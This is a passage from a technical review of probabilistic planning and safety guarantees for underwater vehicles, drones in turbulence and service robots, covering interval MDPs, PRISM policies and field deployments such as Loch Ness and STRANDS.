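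Thirty safe runs are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Even if all were independent, a vehicle that failed in 9.5% of missions would complete 30 without a failure one time in twenty. The task was also fairly easy, because about 83% of the cells off Norway and 90% in the other two areas had no shallow neighbour and were safe in any current. Stephens and colleagues had no competing method to compare theirs with, because earlier safe-exploration algorithms could not handle uncertain movement.

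The simulated sea also resembled the planner's model in ways that a real sea might not. The same vehicle simulator supplied both the planner's probabilities and the "true" outcomes, so the runs could not reveal errors in how the simulator represented the vehicle. Stephens and colleagues chose a lengthscale of 4 kilometres because it suited the current data for this region. The currents were more realistic, since they came from an oceanographic dataset and varied along the vehicle's route, while the planner's outcome probabilities depended only on the current where the vehicle dived.

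A bigger omission is that the Gaussian process uses position but not time, so it gives an hours-old reading the same weight as a new one. Ten moves take more than six hours, long enough for a tidal current to reverse. Adding time to the kernel, as Wachi and colleagues did for changing hazards, would address this.

Planners for underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, have had only limited testing at sea. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) describes an earlier planner, based on a Markov decision process, that used currents at several depths and was tested in a field trial. It modelled the combined velocity of vehicle and water as a normal distribution, which gave the probability of the glider moving into each of the eight surrounding grid cells. The grid had to be very coarse for value iteration to compute a policy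 in advance. A newer planner based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error in simulation, ignored forecast errors and did not adjust the plan to where the glider actually surfaced. Its field trial covered only one trajectory.

### The Loch Ness trial

Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues tested a planner in the water on a different task, collecting data from underwater sensors. Affordable acoustic modems reach about 2 kilometres and carry only hundreds of bits per second, and a permanent relay at the surface is expensive. A vehicle can visit the sensor nodes instead, but its time is limited, and what each node holds is unknown until the node reports it.

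The usual model for a vehicle that is unsure of its position is a POMDP over a grid of possible locations. Budd and colleagues avoided this by defining each underwater waypoint as a set of nodes that the vehicle can contact. To reach the waypoint "in contact with nodes 2 and 5", for example, the vehicle heads for the midpoint between them and starts pinging when it estimates that it is close. The planner then places it at the waypoint that matches the nodes that reply. A 50-metre position error doesn't change which waypoint the planner selects if the same nodes reply. If the vehicle gets completely lost, it has to surface, take a GPS fix and continue from the nearest surface waypoint.

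The model is a *timed MDP*, in which each action has a random outcome and a random duration. Its state records the waypoint, the time elapsed and the vehicle's information about the data on each node. Budd and colleagues obtained the probabilities by repeatedly simulating every move between waypoints, with random currents, control errors and failed pings, and counting how often each destination and duration occurred. They ruled out travel along the surface because of waves and ships.

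PRISM solved the model by value iteration before the mission. The vehicle stored the resulting policy as a database of about 1 gigabyte and chose each action by looking up one entry. This suits a cheap vehicle with little computing power, but the method does not scale well. Each node had six possible data states, including "not yet contacted", so five nodes and ten waypoints give 77,760 combinations, before counting time. Ten nodes would give more than 600 million.

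The vehicle was an ecoSUB, a type that the National Oceanography Centre (2018) describes as less than a metre long and 4 kilograms in weight. At Loch Ness it had 75 minutes to collect data from five nodes. Records of rare events scored 5 points per byte and routine measurements scored 1. For comparison, Budd and colleagues programmed a rule-based mission of the kind common in industry, in which the vehicle was meant to visit the nodes by the shortest route and spend equal time at each.

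| | PRISM policy | Rule-based mission |
|---|---|---|
| Loch Ness, one run each | 8,860 | 5,256 |
| Simulation, mean of 20 runs | 7,939 | 5,527 |
| Simulation, standard deviation | 800 | 1,454 |

In the field, the vehicle following the policy skipped the most distant node because staying near the others was expected to yield more data in the time left. It scored 69% more than the rule-based mission. Each mission was run only once, so the trials do not measure how much scores vary from day to day. The simulations give a better estimate of the advantage, 44%. That difference is about 6.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Budd and colleagues tuned the simulators to match conditions in the field trials, so the similarity between the simulated and real scores is not an independent test of the model.

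The score measured the value of the data, not safety. The model included no forbidden states and no probability of losing the vehicle, so the policy came with no guarantee that the vehicle would return. Such a guarantee would require failure rates, which engineers have to estimate from records of many dives.

The trial also tested navigation very little. The loch has negligible tidal currents, and the vehicle pinged the nodes every 3 seconds. At 1 metre per second, it would travel 3 metres between pings, so even a 30% error would add less than a metre. Budd and colleagues say the main uncertainty was what data the nodes held.

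Further navigation tests in simulation lengthened the interval between pings to 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Both methods collected less data, but the policy's lead grew. Even 30 seconds is short compared with the hours a vehicle may spend out of range on an open-sea survey.

### Learning the current during a mission

A policy computed on shore cannot include every current a vehicle might meet in unfamiliar water. The vehicle can instead replan on board as measurements come in, taking into account at each step that later measurements will bring more information.

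For example, a vehicle that travels at 0.6 metres per second through the water can reach its goal through a 3-kilometre channel or by a sheltered 3.6-kilometre route with no current. The channel has a current of 0.3 metres per second, which is equally likely to help or oppose the vehicle. The vehicle can measure this current only once it is inside the channel.

| Plan | Current helps | Current opposes | Average |
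|---|---|---|---|
| Take the channel regardless | 56 min | 167 min | 111 min |
| Take the sheltered route | 100 min | 100 min | 100 min |
| Enter the channel, turn back after 300 m if the current opposes | 56 min | 122 min | 89 min |

The average current in the channel is zero. A planner that used only this average would expect the channel to take 83 minutes and would choose it. The true average travel time is 111 minutes, because an opposing current adds more time than a helpful one saves. The best plan is to enter the channel and measure the current, but a planner can find this plan only if it considers what the vehicle will do after the measurement.

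Budd, Duckworth and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Single-Episode Missions in Partially Unknown Environments* (2022). Their planner uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures from the vehicle's present position and concentrates on the promising ones. A Gaussian process estimates the currents and the uncertainty in those estimates. In principle, every simulated measurement should update the Gaussian process, but doing that thousands of times is slow.

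Their solution is to draw one complete map of possible currents from the Gaussian process at the start of each simulated future, and to treat that map as the truth until the future ends. In the channel example, about half the maps would have a helpful current and half an opposing one, and the search would find that turning back is better when the current is opposing. Budd and colleagues proved that this produces every sequence of actions and measurements with the same probability as updating the Gaussian process at each step. The probabilities match because drawing related values together gives the same distribution as drawing them one at a time, each conditional on those before it. After every real move, the vehicle measures the current, updates the Gaussian process and searches again.

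The planner was tested in simulation on ten randomly generated missions, with 25 repeats for each method and computing time. The missions covered areas of 10 by 10 kilometres, with currents from a real dataset and a vehicle speed of 0.6 metres per second. The shortcut allowed about 40 times as many simulated futures per second as one established approach and about 100 times as many as another. With one second of computing per move, the vehicle's travel time was already close to the best achievable with full knowledge of the currents.

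Planning time matters less for an underwater vehicle than for a robot in a radioactive room. When Budd and colleagues used the same planner to minimise a robot's radiation dose, longer searches produced better routes, but the robot absorbed radiation while it stood still to plan. With 3 seconds per decision, it spent about half the mission planning. An underwater vehicle takes about 14 minutes to travel the 500 metres between neighbouring grid points, so a few seconds of planning make little difference.

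The planner minimises average travel time, with no forbidden areas. It returns an action without a proven bound on the result, whereas PRISM computes the expected score of a policy for the whole model. Budd and colleagues assumed that current measurements have almost no noise and that the vehicle always eventually reaches the next grid point. The second assumption fails if the vehicle faces an opposing current faster than 0.6 metres per second. They acknowledge that results may differ on a real vehicle, but expect a smaller difference for route planning than for low-level control.

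### When the best average is too risky

Turning back after 300 metres gives the shortest average time in the channel example, but it takes 122 minutes in half of cases. If the battery lasts 110 minutes, the operator should choose the sheltered route, even though it is slower on average.

Forecasts of currents often disagree. *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles* (2026) takes a set of forecasts with a probability for each and computes the path with the lowest mean travel time. It also finds the best path under each forecast separately, so an operator could see how much the best path depends on which forecast is right. But the path with the lowest mean time can still take so long under one of the forecasts that the vehicle runs out of power.

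One remedy is to use a penalty that grows faster than mission length. In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) do this with a parameter γ between 0 and 1. If travel is measured in units of ten minutes, a mission of c units receives a penalty of (1/γ)ᶜ, and the planner minimises the average penalty.

| Plan | Mean time | Average penalty, γ = 0.95 | Average penalty, γ = 0.7 |
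|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the channel and turn back if necessary | 89 min | 1.60 | 42.7 |
| Sheltered route | 100 min | 1.67 | 35.4 |

When γ is close to 1, the penalty hardly changes the ranking by average time. At 0.7, the 122-minute outcome has the most influence on the ranking, and the sheltered route comes first. An operator may find γ hard to choose because it does not correspond directly to a battery limit or a probability of failure.

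Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues therefore use γ only to generate a range of candidate plans. They draw random values of γ, find the best plan for each value in a simple MDP, and have a path planner fill in the detailed movements. A physics simulator then runs each detailed plan several times, and the operator or the software compares the mean and spread of the results. This checks the plans against a more realistic model than the one that produced them, and takes much less computation than searching for a plan in that model.

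Their experiment had a simulated vehicle inspect underwater tanks. It compared five plans, with ten runs of each:

| Plan | Path length | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | 293 s | 1.4 s |
| 2 | 47 m | 297 s | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 64 m | 322 s | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 34 m | 294 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 58 m | 305 s | 0.3 s |

Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues prefer plan 4 because it takes almost the same time as plan 1 and varies much less. The variance is 0.02 for plan 4 and 1.92 for plan 1, but even plan 1 typically varies by less than 1.5 seconds on a five-minute mission, which few operators would notice. A better reason to avoid a short route is the risk of a collision in the narrow gap between tanks. The spread of mission times does not measure that risk, and the paper gives no collision counts.

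Ten runs would also be too few to rule out rare accidents. The method can include random currents, but these runs varied only the position of one tank.

### Safe regions without a map

The planners above choose where to go over hundreds of metres or several kilometres, but none of them prevents the vehicle from hitting an uncharted rock on the way. *Instantaneous Planning, Control and Safety for Navigation in Unknown Underwater Spaces* (Karthik, Ekansh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *invariant regions*, which a vehicle provably never leaves while a given controller steers it.

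Their controller turns the vehicle towards a nearby target and moves it forward in such a way that its distance from the target never increases. The vehicle therefore stays inside a sphere centred on the target, with its own starting point on the surface. If the sphere contains no obstacles, the vehicle cannot hit one. Sonar supplies a cloud of points where sound has bounced off something. For a point at distance ρ, at an angle θ from the direction of the target, the sphere is clear if its radius r satisfies

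r ≤ ρ / (2 cos θ)

If a rock is 10 metres straight ahead, the target can be at most 5 metres away. If the rock is instead 60 degrees to one side, the limit is 10 metres. To allow for sonar readings that can be wrong by half a metre, the software treats the rock ahead as 9.5 metres away, which lowers the limit to 4.75 metres. The formula treats the vehicle as a point, so an engineer would also have to allow for its size.

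The software checks every sonar point, chooses the safe target closest to the final destination, and repeats this as the vehicle moves and new readings arrive. In simulation, each calculation took about 222 milliseconds on average for 1,343 points. The simulated vehicle reached its destination among fixed obstacles and among slowly drifting ones. Karthik and colleagues do not prove that the vehicle will always arrive, because their argument requires each new target to be closer to the destination than the last, and they say only that this is "generally satisfied". A vehicle in a dead end could therefore stay safe but never reach its destination.

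The safety proof also leaves out currents. Its equations assume that the vehicle moves only in the direction it is facing. If the vehicle travels at 0.5 metres per second and its target is 60 degrees off its heading, it approaches the target at 0.25 metres per second, so a current of 0.3 metres per second away from the target would push it out of the sphere. Karthik and colleagues say that a controller able to resist such disturbances would preserve the guarantee, but they do not give a controller proven to do this. An engineer who knew the maximum current could also use smaller spheres with a margin around them, like the wider margins for sensor error.

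Karthik and colleagues also tested how well the simulated vehicle could navigate by dead reckoning alone. In one set of runs, when the vehicle came within 10 metres of its destination, its position estimate was off by 0.5 metres with one update a second and by 0.2 millimetres with 20 updates a second. A real vehicle with an error of 10% of the distance travelled would be off by 1 metre after 10 metres. Faster updates reduced the simulated errors because those errors came mainly from adding up velocities in coarse time steps. They would not correct the error caused by a current that the vehicle's sensors do not detect.

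## Computing a guarantee for a drone in turbulence

Stephens and colleagues estimated where their underwater vehicle would surface by simulating each move 2,000 times and counting the outcomes, and they treated the resulting fractions as exact. Such errors matter more for a drone among buildings, because one gust can push it into a wall. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) compute a guarantee that accounts for having only a limited number of gust samples. Their method replaces the drone's continuous motion with a finite model, called an *abstraction*, which in this case is an interval MDP.

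### Why a Gaussian is a poor model of gusts

Many control methods assume that process noise follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution because this keeps the calculations manageable. The assumption is a poor fit for a drone in turbulence, and the errors matter most for rare, strong gusts.

Suppose the air is calm 95% of the time and gusty 5% of the time. The drone's sideways movement in one time step has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in calm air and 1.5 metres in gusty air. A Gaussian with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 0.44 metres. The nearest wall is 1.5 metres to one side.

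| | Chance of reaching the wall in one step | Chance over 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the same variance | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Calm and gusty air modelled separately | 0.79% | 40% |

Wind can also have more than one typical strength. Near a street corner, it might blow at 1 metre per second in the shelter of a building and 7 outside it. A Gaussian fitted to equal numbers of both readings would make 4 metres per second the most likely value, although the drone would rarely meet it. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (2025) simulates a quadrotor landing in such wind. Across 50 wind sequences, a controller whose wind model allowed for several typical strengths could fly less cautiously than two alternatives.

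### A drone with two variables

Badings and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution at all. Their introductory example is a drone moving along a line, with position p and velocity v. At each step the controller picks a value u between −4 and 4:

p′ = p + v + 0.5u + w₁

v′ = v + u + w₂

The terms w₁ and w₂ are the process noise. If the steps last one second and distances are in metres, u is an acceleration in metres per second squared. The equations are *linear*, meaning they only add fixed multiples of the position, velocity and control.

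A single value of u cannot bring the drone to both a chosen position and a chosen velocity. Badings and colleagues therefore group the steps in pairs. In still air, two steps give

p″ = p + 2v + 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂

v″ = v + u₁ + u₂

For example, suppose the drone is at 0.3 metres, drifting backwards at 0.2 metres per second, and should come to rest at 2 metres. The only solution is u₁ = 2.0 and u₂ = −1.8, so the drone accelerates and then brakes. Both values are within the limits.

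### Dividing the states into regions

The next step is to divide the possible positions and velocities into rectangular regions. Each region becomes one state of a Markov decision process, and one extra state covers everything outside the grid and counts as failure. Each action is an attempt to reach the centre of a particular region.

An action is available in a region only if the drone can carry it out from every point there. To check this, Badings and colleagues work backwards from the target, calculating every starting point from which some permitted control would bring the drone exactly to the target in still air. If these points include the whole region, the action is available.

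Suppose each region spans 2 metres in position and 2 metres per second in velocity, and the drone is in the region centred on position 0 and velocity 0. The action should bring it to rest at position 2 metres. This takes u₁ = 2 from the centre of the region, but 4.5 from the corner at −1 metre and −1 metre per second, which exceeds the limit, so the action is unavailable throughout the region. If the regions are half as wide in both directions, the worst corner requires only 3.25 and the action becomes available. Smaller regions make more actions available but also make the model larger.

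The method of Badings and colleagues works backwards from the target, so the drone ends up at the target plus the noise wherever in the region it starts. Every point in the region therefore has the same outcome probabilities. Most other abstraction methods work forwards from the region, which introduces errors that grow with the length of the mission. Working backwards avoids these errors, but it leaves out some manoeuvres that a real drone could make, so the drone may do better than in the finite model.

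### From gust samples to probability ranges

The engineer estimates the transition probabilities from N samples of the noise, taken from flight records or a simulator. The same samples work for every action because the software centres them on each action's target and counts how many fall in each region. If 900 out of 1,000 samples land in the intended region, the point estimate of the probability of reaching it is 0.90.

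Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin of error for such an estimate. It is simpler than the method Badings and colleagues use, but it shows how the number of samples affects the result. With probability at least 1 − β, the true value is within

ε = √(ln(2/β) / 2N)

of the estimate. The table uses 99% confidence, or β = 0.01. The last column is for a drone that must land in the intended region five times in a row, and it raises the lower end of the range to the fifth power.

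| Samples | Margin ε | Range | Guarantee over five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.737 to 1 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.849 to 0.951 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.884 to 0.916 | 0.54 |
| Bare estimate treated as exact | – | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The drone and the wind are the same in every row, so the guarantee improves only because the engineer has more data. Each tenfold increase in samples narrows the margin by a factor of about three.

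Badings and colleagues get their ranges from the *scenario approach*, a branch of optimisation theory that works with random samples. In practice it also comes down to counting. If M of the N samples miss the region, the lower limit is the value of p that solves

β/2N = Σ C(N, i) · (1 − p)ⁱ · pᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to M

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. In words, p is so low that M or fewer misses would be a freak result, with a probability of only β/2N.

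For 900 hits out of 1,000, this gives a lower limit of 0.852, almost the same as Hoeffding's 0.849. For 990 hits, it gives 0.968 instead of 0.939, which raises the five-step guarantee from 0.73 to 0.85. A tighter limit helps most at probabilities close to 1, because a safe flight depends on them. But in the comparisons by Badings and colleagues, Hoeffding's inequality gave the better upper limits.

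A weakness of the model is that it assigns zero probability to any region where no sample lands, although the paper's own formula would allow a probability of up to about 0.4% with 3,200 samples. If the samples don't include gusts strong enough to carry the drone into a particular obstacle, that collision is impossible in the model.

### Planning for the worst case

Ordinary value iteration multiplies each outcome's probability by its value. With ranges, the software first picks the least favourable probabilities that fit the ranges and add up to 1:

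V(s) ← maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

It gives every outcome its lower limit, then assigns what is left to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper limits. For one action, the calculation might look like this:

| Outcome | Chance of success from there | Range | Bare estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Narrow gap | 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
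| Obstacle | 0 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Value of the action | | | 0.816 | 0.762 |

The software repeats this for every action and keeps the one with the highest worst-case value. Badings and colleagues extended PRISM to do this computation. The result is pessimistic because the software picks the worst case separately for each state and action, even though the same wind distribution applies to all of them.

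PRISM also computes the best success probability under the most favourable values in the ranges. If the required probability is 0.75 and this upper bound is below 0.75, the software stops, because more samples are unlikely to help. If the lower bound exceeds 0.75, the engineer can use the policy. If 0.75 lies between the two bounds, the software doubles the number of samples and tries again.

To use the policy as a controller, the drone measures its position and velocity, finds the region that contains them, looks up that region's target and solves the two-step equations for u₁ and u₂. It fixes both values at the start, so it cannot respond to a gust in the first step until the second step ends. If the gust adds 0.5 metres per second to the drone's velocity, the drone moves an extra 0.5 metres during the second step. The noise for each pair of steps includes this extra movement.

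### Confidence in the whole model

A confidence of 99% applies to one range. If a model has five ranges, the chance that all of them contain their true values is at least 95%. If it has 100 or more, the 1% risks add up to at least 100%, so the sum no longer guarantees anything.

The remedy is to make β much smaller. In a second case study, Badings and colleagues plan a satellite's approach to another satellite, using 158,125 regions and the same number of actions. Pairing every action with every region would give about 25 billion ranges, but on a regular grid the probability depends only on how far the region is from the target, so only about 6.4 million ranges are different. They set β to 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ to get 95% confidence in the whole model.

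That level of confidence lowers the guarantee only a little, because the margin depends on the logarithm of β. With 10,000 samples, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 0.031 instead of 0.016, which lowers the five-step guarantee from 0.54 to 0.50. Restoring the original margin would take about 3.7 times as many samples.

The drone experiment used a looser setting, with β at 0.01 and 25,515 regions, so the combined error bound is far above 1 and gives no useful confidence in the model as a whole. Under the paper's general rule, 95% confidence would need a β of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Hoeffding's formula suggests that keeping the ranges equally narrow would then take about 4.5 times as many samples.

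### The simulated flights

The drone in the experiment moves in three dimensions, so its state has six variables, a position and a velocity in each direction. It must have a probability of at least 0.75 of reaching a goal area within 64 time steps without hitting one of several obstacles. The Dryden model, a standard description of turbulence in aircraft engineering, generates the gusts at a low and a high setting.

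At the low turbulence setting, the best route was a short path through a narrow gap. At the high setting, the risk of hitting an obstacle in the gap was too great, so the drone took a longer path with more room. A planner that ignored turbulence would have had no reason to take the longer path.

Badings and colleagues then compared the interval MDP with a plain MDP that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. They tried sample sizes from 25 to 12,800 at the high setting and simulated each policy 10,000 times. With the plain MDP, the simulated success rate was much lower than the probability PRISM had computed, but with the interval MDP it never fell below the computed bound. The bound reached 0.75 at 3,200 samples. By then the model had almost 24 million transitions, and the computation had taken about 22 minutes in total, starting from 25 samples.

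The plain MDP fails partly because, as in the tunnel example, the planner favours actions whose risk the estimates understate.

A safe bound can still be far below the drone's real chances. The same article gives exact figures for a spacecraft docking problem:

| Samples | Guarantee, normal noise | Simulated success | Guarantee, tenfold noise variance | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
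| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The additional samples mainly raised the guarantee towards the actual success rate and hardly changed how well the spacecraft flew. With 25 samples, the guarantee is low enough that an engineer might reject a controller that works almost every time. A competing sampling method that computes no such ranges estimated a 0.40 chance of success under the stronger noise, but its controller succeeded in 19% of simulated runs.

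*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) obtains a stronger guarantee from a small number of samples. It treats the gusts of an entire 64-step flight as one sample and bounds the probability that the whole mission succeeds, instead of bounding each transition and combining the results. On a version of the same drone problem, it guaranteed a success probability above 64%, compared with 38% for the abstraction method.

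All of these results come from simulation. The gusts in the test flights and the samples used for planning came from the same Dryden model, so the experiments show that the method works with few samples, but not whether the model resembles the wind in a particular street. They may not be a hard test of non-Gaussian noise either. In its standard form, the Dryden model produces gusts by filtering Gaussian noise, so the wind speeds are also Gaussian.

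### Testing the assumptions

**Linear dynamics.** The method assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion exactly, including the drone's mass. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) considers a drone whose mass is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. If the controller in the earlier example assumes 1 kilogram but the drone's mass is 0.75, the same forces produce a third more acceleration, and the drone reaches 2.7 metres instead of 2. At 1.25 kilograms, it reaches only 1.58 metres. Either error could put the drone in a different region.

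An extension of the method plans for every mass in the range, without assuming that any value is more likely than another. The same approach can cover the error from approximating a drone's nonlinear motion with linear equations, as long as the engineer can put a limit on that error, though a larger limit weakens the guarantee.

Real quadrotors also have to tilt to accelerate sideways, so a fuller model would have twelve variables. The 25,515 regions correspond to only five or six divisions per variable. Dividing twelve variables just as finely would take about 650 million regions. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) reduces a twelve-variable quadcopter model to two variables by making the quadcopter stop and level out every 2.5 seconds. The planner then tracks only the horizontal position, but the drone flies more slowly.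 This flight was also simulated, with Gaussian noise.

**Independent gusts.** The method treats the noise in each step as unrelated to the noise before it, but a real gust can last for several steps. Suppose a drone hits a wall only after two strong gusts in a row, and 10% of steps have a strong gust. If gusts are independent, the chance that two consecutive steps both have a strong gust is 1%. If half of all strong gusts continue into the next step, the chance is 5%. More samples would not reveal the problem, because the method uses only how often each gust strength occurs and ignores the order.

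One solution is to add the current wind to the state, as with the lighting in the doorway example. Five wind levels in each of three directions would multiply the drone's 25,515 regions by 125, to about 3.2 million.

**A fixed distribution.** The samples must come from the same wind distribution as the flight. Samples taken on a calm morning are little use for predicting the wind on a stormy afternoon, and Badings and colleagues call this assumption questionable in practice. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) tests a different controller on a simulated quadrotor with noise described as time-varying. At each step, the simulator randomly picks either Gaussian or uniform noise. If the odds of each stay the same, the overall distribution doesn't change, so the test is much easier than a change in the weather. A drone could update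 its probability ranges during operation.

**Known position.** The controller uses the drone's exact position and velocity. If the position estimate is off by 0.2 metres and the velocity estimate by 0.3 metres per second in the same direction, the drone misses its target by 0.8 metres under the two-step equations, even without wind. The experiment had no sensor noise. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work with the same drone experiment, leaves measurement noise to future research.

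The method also handles only certain requirements, mainly reach-avoid ones. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the analysis of interval MDPs to a broader class of temporal logic, which can express tasks such as patrolling two areas in turn indefinitely. Its tests included drone models that were built with the software of Badings and colleagues and had up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions.

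### Planning a search in PRISM

Gusts affect a drone over seconds, but it also needs a plan for the whole mission. The 2016 PRISM model of a drone searching for objects had a fixed search path. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, by Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, uses PRISM to compute more of the drone's decisions, starting with when to recharge.

Under a fixed rule, the drone returned to base whenever its battery fell below a threshold. PRISM's optimised strategy was to recharge when the drone happened to be near the base. In one layout with two objects, this cut the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975. PRISM optimised the recharging for objects in known positions, so some of the gain may come from information a real drone would not have.

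When PRISM also chose the search path, the objects' positions had to be hidden, or the drone would have flown straight to them. A POMDP would be the natural model, but PRISM's implementation of it could not handle the problem, so Giaquinta and colleagues used an ordinary MDP that records which cells the drone has searched. The chance of finding an object in a new cell is the number of objects left divided by the number of unsearched cells. With two objects and 16 unsearched cells, it is 1 in 8.

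This works because every unsearched cell is equally likely to hold an object. However, the model has to record which cells have been searched, so it grows quickly. For one object, a 4 by 4 grid needed about 400,000 states, a 5 by 4 grid 5.3 million and a 6 by 4 grid 64.5 million. Two drones on a 5 by 4 grid needed 293 million.

In *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues tested one of these policies in a more detailed simulator that included the drone's flight dynamics, camera and random faults. They ran 4,000 missions with three objects on a 5 by 5 grid and compared the policy with a fixed search path.

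| | Fixed path | PRISM policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average mission time | 178.4 s | 139.1 s |
| Average battery use | 100.1 | 75.3 |
| Missions that missed an object | 24.9% | 34.0% |
| Successful missions | 69.7% | 63.3% |

The policy was faster but failed more often. PRISM had minimised only the expected mission time, so the calculation did not favour the more reliable search. The MDP also left out the simulator's random faults. To shrink the policy file, Fraser and colleagues had cut it from about 400 million entries to 4,000, keeping only the states that the drone could reach if everything went as modelled. In 332 missions (8.3%), the drone reached a state missing from the file, and they counted these as failures.

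In another version, the drone switched to the fixed path when this happened. The published success rate for this version is also 63.3%, but this seems to be a mistake, because the listed failure rates add up to 32.8%, which implies a success rate of 67.2%. That figure also fits the 47% success rate reported for the missions that switched. At that rate, the switch recovered more than half of the lost reliability, but the fixed path still succeeded slightly more often.

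### Flights in real wind

Researchers have recently flown real drones in wind from fans. Several experiments used the Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighs about as much as a golf ball. In *GustPilot* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the drone's velocity, and an onboard controller counteracts winds of up to 7 metres per second. *SEAL* (2025) estimates the wind's effect during flight and uses the estimate for both planning and control. Its tests included real flights and moving obstacles.

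*End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) deals with wind that persists from one step to the next. Its controller estimates the steady push of the wind together with the drone's position and velocity. A Crazyflie drone started half a metre from a fan, flew to a point 1.9 metres downwind and held position there. Hand-tuned controllers also resisted the wind, but they took longer to settle and stayed slightly off target.

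*Neural Barriers* (2026) adds a statistical bound on prediction error to the flight controller. In the test, a Crazyflie drone had to stay at least 1 metre horizontally from the centre of each obstacle while fans blew air at 7.62 metres per second. The software compared the drone's predicted and measured motion over about the last second, using up to 120 samples, and set the bound at a level meant to cover 90% of prediction errors. It recalculated the bound ten times a second, so it could adapt to changing wind much faster than a policy computed before take-off.

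The 90% applies to individual prediction errors, not to the whole flight, just as the 0.99 in the mine applies to each choice of goal. Samples taken within a single second are also closely related, since one gust can affect all of them. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position 120 times a second with cameras around the room, and a delivery drone in a street has no such system.

In *When Should a Robot Replan?* (2026), a real Crazyflie followed plans from a grid-based MDP, an approach closer to the method of Badings and colleagues. Software simulated the wind by disturbing the drone's controller during flight. The drone flew 15 layouts at each of three obstacle densities. As with the thirty underwater runs, so few flights would be weak evidence of reliability even if they all succeeded.

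## Operating mobile robots among people in offices and care homes

People react to a robot by stepping aside, stopping to look or standing in its way, whereas a gust of wind does not depend on a drone's planned path. People also move for their own reasons, and corridors are crowded at some hours and empty at others.

These habits affect an MDP in different ways. If people only wander, an engineer can treat them as noise and estimate how often they block a corridor. If traffic changes by the hour, the transition probabilities have to depend on the time of day. People's reactions to the robot are harder to include, because the probability P(s′ | s, a) is supposed to stay the same whatever policy the robot follows. If a new policy takes the robot closer to people, they may behave differently, and the probabilities used to compute the policy would no longer apply.

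### Four deployments in an office and a care home

STRANDS, a European research project, ran robots in working buildings for weeks at a time. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes the first four deployments. Two were in an office of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, where the robot checked fire doors and looked for unusual objects and movements. The other two were in Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care facility for elderly people in Vienna. There the robot guided visitors, assisted with walking therapy, and showed the date and the day's menu to residents, some of whom may have had severe dementia.

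| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Separate runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Longest run | 7 days 3 h | 6 days 19 h | 15 days 6 h | 28 days |
| Total running time | 20 days 19 h | 21 days | 27 days 8 h | 35 days 3 h |
| Autonomy percentage | 38.8% | 18.3% | 53.5% | 51.1% |

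The autonomy percentage is the share of the robot's permitted working time, usually office hours, that it spent on tasks. If the figure is 51%, the robot may have spent the other 49% charging rather than needing help from people. Hawes and colleagues introduced the measure because a robot can easily achieve a long run by doing nothing.

A run ended when the robot failed beyond recovery or needed an expert to step in. The STRANDS runs averaged 58 hours, largely because the robots could dock and recharge by themselves. Four robots in an earlier project, CoBot, covered 1,006 kilometres, but in 3,199 runs that averaged about 24 minutes.

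In 2014, most runs ended because the project's own software crashed or locked up. In 2015, two of the seven runs ended because of bugs in that software, four because of faults in other hardware or software, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands. A planner's model of corridors and doors includes none of these events, so a high computed probability of reaching a destination would have been a poor guide to how long the robot would keep running.

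### Help from bystanders

The robots also had failures that did not end a run. When a robot got stuck, its software worked through a list of recovery actions. The table gives the totals for the two 2015 deployments.

| Problem | Recovery actions | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask people nearby for help | 177 | 148 |
| No valid path | Wait and retry, reverse along the last path, ask for help | 707 | 993 |
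| Stuck on carpet | Drive the motors faster | 16 | 247 |

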